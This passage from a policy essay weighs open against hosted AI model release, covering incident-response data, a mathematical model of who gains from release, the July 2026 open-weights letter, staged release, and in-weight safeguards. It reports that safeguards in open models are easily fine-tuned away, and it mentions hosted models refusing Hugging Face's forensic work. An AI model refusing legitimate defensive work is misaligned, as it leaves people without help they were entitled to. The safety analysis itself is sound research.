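Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public records of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD's monitor supplied 72 per cent. For each entry, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list the responses described in one news article. It found at least one response in 6,902 entries. The same model then labelled each entry with up to five of 32 response types.

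The 32 types fall into eight categories. Four come from an earlier MIT taxonomy of measures that organizations can plan in advance: governance, technical security, operating procedures and transparency. The researchers added four for what happens after something goes wrong:

- restricting or withdrawing a system
- action by courts, police or regulators
- compensation and market measures, such as removal from an app store
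- denial or avoidance

Investigation was the most common type of response. Courts, police or regulators were involved in 34 to 45 per cent of the labelled entries, depending on the collection. Responses included restricting or withdrawing a system in 20 to 25 per cent, and denial or avoidance in 3 to 4 per cent.

These figures reflect press coverage more than behaviour. Journalists report lawsuits and fines more readily than engineering fixes, and they rarely write about a company's silence. The researchers also counted a promise to act the same as an action, and they used only one article per incident, often the first, so they missed many later responses. GPT-5-mini classified 5 per cent of the AI Incident Database's entries as having no response, compared with 35 per cent of the OECD's. A gap that large probably comes from how the collections choose articles.

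Two people independently labelled 300 entries to check the labels. In cases where at least one of them chose a label, both chose it 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini's overlap with each person was higher, at 76 and 81 per cent, so it was about as consistent as a human coder. But all three worked only from the labels' names, without definitions, so they could have misread a label in the same way.

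The researchers left recording response times to future work and did not separate hosted systems from open-weight ones. News articles would be a poor basis for comparing the two, because hosted providers have press offices, while someone who shuts down a private copy of a model is unlikely to tell a journalist.

### A model of who gains from release

Withholding a model's weights delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) develops this point mathematically. An intelligence agency might steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers (distillation), or use a foreign release, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have none of these options.

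Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. Adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so the capability it gains from release is:

gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute without a release. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), release adds 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders.

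Commey's central result is that withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage over defenders when adversaries find substitutes faster. Release can still benefit adversaries more than defenders, but at these rates, after one year, the model would have to be over 28 per cent more useful to adversaries. Opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, gain the most from release, close to 1, because they would otherwise have almost nothing. Release could therefore help them most even if it helps defenders more than spies.

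Commey scores each policy by combining these gains with the other benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. The table shows each policy's score at the baseline values (closer to zero is better) and how often it ranked first when Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs.

| Policy | Baseline score | Came first, main test | Came first, wider ranges |
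|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Hosted or restricted access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not the odds that a policy is right. Widening the input ranges nearly doubled the share of cases in which hosted access came first. That share also depended heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38 per cent in the highest.

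Two of the baseline values look optimistic. They are that, compared with minimally restricted weights, hosted access prevents 96 per cent of opportunistic misuse and removable safeguards prevent 62 per cent. xAI's handling of Grok suggests that the first figure is too high for a reluctant provider. The second assumes that most casual users will leave the safeguards in place, but they can use models from which someone else has removed them. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models altered to disable safeguards.

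Commey also treats misuse of a hosted model as a steady flow, so the analysis can't account for whether a provider takes an hour or a month to ban a fraudster.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea on 24 July in his first post on X, where he shared an open letter. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

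Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that a ban would miss its target because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He agreed that open weights widen access and increase competition, but disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

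Critics quoted by The Next Web attributed Anthropic's position to its business model. But Nvidia, which sells the chips people use to run open models, also has a commercial interest in the dispute, so commercial motives don't favour either side.

The letter's signatories concede that hosting a model has one advantage, since released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". A provider that hosts its model can watch for misuse, cut off a user, deliver a fix to every customer and even block access in a single country. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several violations and reopened it that spring, according to news reports collected by Popchanovska and colleagues.

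Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 within hours also supports this case, but xAI's 16-day delay shows that a provider may not use its power. Attackers who lose access can also switch to other models, and for some, this may mean only a small loss of capability. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025.

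The argument for control is stronger in biology than in software. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Giving defenders the same model would not close that gap. In Commey's terms, the model would be far more useful to attackers than to defenders and the losses would be irreversible, both of which favour control. Software defenders can write and distribute a patch within days, so the best policy for one field may be wrong for the other.

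The signatories' best argument is that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Because of one government letter in June 2026, everyone lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and security users lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. No government could have done that to a model already running on defenders' own machines. But a flaw in a widely copied model can still affect all its users, and each would have to replace their own copy.

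They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for forensic work after hosted models refused to do it, which supports this argument, but this was a single case. Some defenders may also be unable to run the models they can download. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized AI chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital could run.

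The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Outsiders do learn from open weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model. But a flaw in a model is harder to find and correct than a faulty line of source code, because the model's weights are billions of numbers whose individual effects are mostly unclear. Even when researchers find a flaw and the developer corrects it, copies of the flawed version remain, as they did with Log4j.

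### Staged release and shared testing

Some researchers reject the choice between open and closed models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after a developer has shown that it can manage the risks. Independent evaluators and standards bodies would set the thresholds, and governments would enforce safeguards and prepare the public for misuse. Amodei similarly wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

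Commey's model gives one way to test whether a head start for defenders would work. The head start succeeds if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a one-year head start and Commey's baseline λ of 0.95 for adversaries, the chance is 70 per cent if defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and 26 per cent if they need two years (μ = 0.5). Doubling the head start in the slower case raises the chance only to 33 per cent, so faster deployment helps much more than a longer wait.

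Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Anthropic's security models, suggests that protecting defenders in an average of five months is ambitious for open-source software. At that average, about two thirds of defenders would be protected after five months. Yet at most 39 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May had a known patch more than five months later. The comparison is rough because the count of patches is incomplete, but even a released patch protects only the users who install it.

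Whether staged release works also depends on what competitors do. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it is also at risk. Without an international agreement on testing, staged release gains time only until a less careful developer releases a similar model.

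### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer that can't recall a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. The most promising method is to filter harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. One filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

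Filtering training data seems to work better for whole technical fields than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. It is hard to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results vary between attempts, and filtering was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. A model trained on filtered data may still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or lets it search the web.

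Tamper resistance is less reliable. It involves training a model so that later training can't easily restore what its developer removed. Developers of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed such training. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo the protection.

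Before releasing an open-weight model, developers rarely test what an attacker could achieve by training it for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test.

Tracing methods could help after an incident. Researchers can compare two models' weights to determine whether one descends from the other, or plant a hidden signature in the weights before release. If police seized a fraudster's computer, these methods might identify the original model and show which safeguards had failed. A hub could use them to find renamed copies of a model it had deleted. But investigators need access to the suspect model, so tracing can't locate private copies. Developers also have trouble making signatures both hard to notice and hard to remove.

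For now, filtering training data is the safeguard most worth requiring against dangerous biological knowledge, because it has better evidence behind it and an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge. None of these methods would have prevented someone from using an open-weight model to write convincing scam messages, which takes no specialist knowledge.

### Secret findings about encryption

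In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Parekh's *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (2026). Government cybersecurity agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that the warning stemmed from unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the cryptography papers Anthropic had just released.

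The two companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause in their research. Two days later, Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) relayed reports by Axios and Reuters that both companies and Google had paused this work after a government request. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research.

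The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) called for careful disclosure because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The officials' fear of theft supports her point. Other researchers with similar AI tools could find the same weaknesses independently, and a pause at three American companies would not stop them.

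Still, withholding these findings hinders defenders less than withholding a model would. Defenders need the model to find flaws in their own software, but they can upgrade their encryption without knowing how to break the old version. In 2024, NIST published the first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, so organizations can start switching now.

But government deadlines for the switch run as late as 2035, and the companies may not be able to keep the details secret that long. Meanwhile, outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the recommended upgrade deals with all of them.
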